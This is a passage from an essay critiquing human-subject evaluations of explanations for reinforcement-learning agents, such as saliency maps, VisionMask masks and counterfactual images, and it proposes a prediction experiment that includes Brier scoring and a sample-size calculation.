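When shown the saliency map, people were confident in almost half of their answers, but those answers were no better than guesses. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, most people thought the agent that was trying to lose lives was eating dots or doing something else sensible.

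The task puts saliency maps at a disadvantage because each map explains a single action and may contain little information about a goal, whereas the video shows the agent playing. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the map made people perform worse than they would have with the frame alone. It does show that people didn't notice how little they learned from the map.

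The last column is the most relevant to VisionMask because participants rated how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, which is close to asking whether a map was helpful. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video (3.50 against 3.56), though accuracy was 24 points higher with the video. The 89 per cent approval for VisionMask's maps therefore doesn't show how well, if at all, participants could predict the agent.

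### How an erased plant can mislead a viewer

An explanation is convincing if it fits what a person already believes about the game, but predicting the agent requires knowing what this particular network does, including where it departs from sensible play. A viewer who assumes that Mario plays sensibly will predict many frames correctly without any explanation, so explanations are most needed for the frames where Mario doesn't play sensibly.

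Erasing an object can strengthen a viewer's false belief about the agent. Suppose a viewer sees Mario go left when a plant is present and jump right when it is erased, and concludes that the agent avoids enemies. Seeing the action change makes the viewer more confident in that conclusion. But if the agent uses this plant only as a landmark, the viewer will make wrong predictions at other pipes.

The Brier score captures this cost. With c for a person's stated confidence in a prediction, from 0 to 1, and o equal to 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

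$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(c_n - o_n)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who gets 12 of 20 predictions right and is 60 per cent sure of each scores 0.24. If the edits raise their confidence to 85 per cent but they still get 12 right, their score worsens to 0.30.

Researchers can be misled in the same way. Greydanus and colleagues first thought that their *Pong* agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen before shooting at the top. They changed their minds because, before the shot, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle and did not highlight the ball. But the agent could still have been following the ball through its memory, which their blur did not alter.

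### Studies that ask people for predictions

Some recent studies do test predictions, but none uses learned masks. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's path and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high with the proposed explanations as with two simpler kinds or none. Explanations written by human experts did not lead to significantly different accuracy. People seem able to learn to predict an agent from an explanation, at least when it describes the agent's behaviour in words.

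*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tests whether an explanation helps people predict agents' behaviour in a new situation. Participants saw a map of a search-and-rescue mission in which a team of agents had failed to do a task, with an explanation of the conditions that weren't met. They then predicted the team's behaviour from a second map. Participants each tried both the paper's explanations and a baseline method, and performed better with the paper's explanations.

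*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing counterfactual states. In the study, a simulated robot fails to make coffee because someone has moved, blocked or removed an object. All 70 participants watched a video of the attempt and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of the scene in which the agent would have acted correctly. Participants then picked an object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations, only one of which was right. Singh and colleagues report that the images significantly improved understanding and also increased satisfaction and trust.

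That result is useful for anyone who has to fix a robot. But Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agent to one layout, and a person might find the fault just by comparing the two pictures. The participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do in a different kitchen.

### The missing experiment

No study described here tests whether erasing marked objects helps people predict an agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tasks with verifiable answers, such as predicting the next action or finding a change that would alter that action. They warn that a counterfactual explanation often contains the answer to the second task. An experiment should therefore test people on different frames from those they learned from.

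Everyone would first study the same 20 Mario frames with the agent's action in each. What else they see depends on their group:

- nothing else
- the mask
- the mask and its edits, with the action after each edit
- a generated counterfactual, checked on the real agent

The edits should include ones that leave the agent's action unchanged, because a viewer who sees only edits that change the action will overestimate how much each object matters. All groups should spend the same amount of time looking at the frames.

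Participants would then predict the agent's action in 20 new frames without any explanation and state their confidence. In half of these frames, the agent should do something that people in a pilot study did not expect. Otherwise, participants could do well by assuming that the agent plays as they would. Some frames should come from other levels and contain other enemies, to identify participants who wrongly concluded that the agent avoids enemies in general when it only reacts to one plant.

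If σ is the standard deviation of people's accuracy and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With σ at 15 percentage points, a difference of 10 points requires 36 people per group and a difference of 5 points requires 142. Groups of about 30, like those of Olson and Huber, could easily miss a modest benefit.

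Comparing the second and third groups would show what the edits add to the mask, including whether they raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. A fifth group could receive masks and edits made for a different agent. If its members feel as sure as those with the right explanations, their confidence comes from having an explanation, whether or not it is for the right agent.

The test frames matter as much as the number of people. The VisionMask study used only nine state-action pairs, so one or two unusually clear frames could have decided the result. Drawing each person's 20 test frames at random from several hundred would avoid this.
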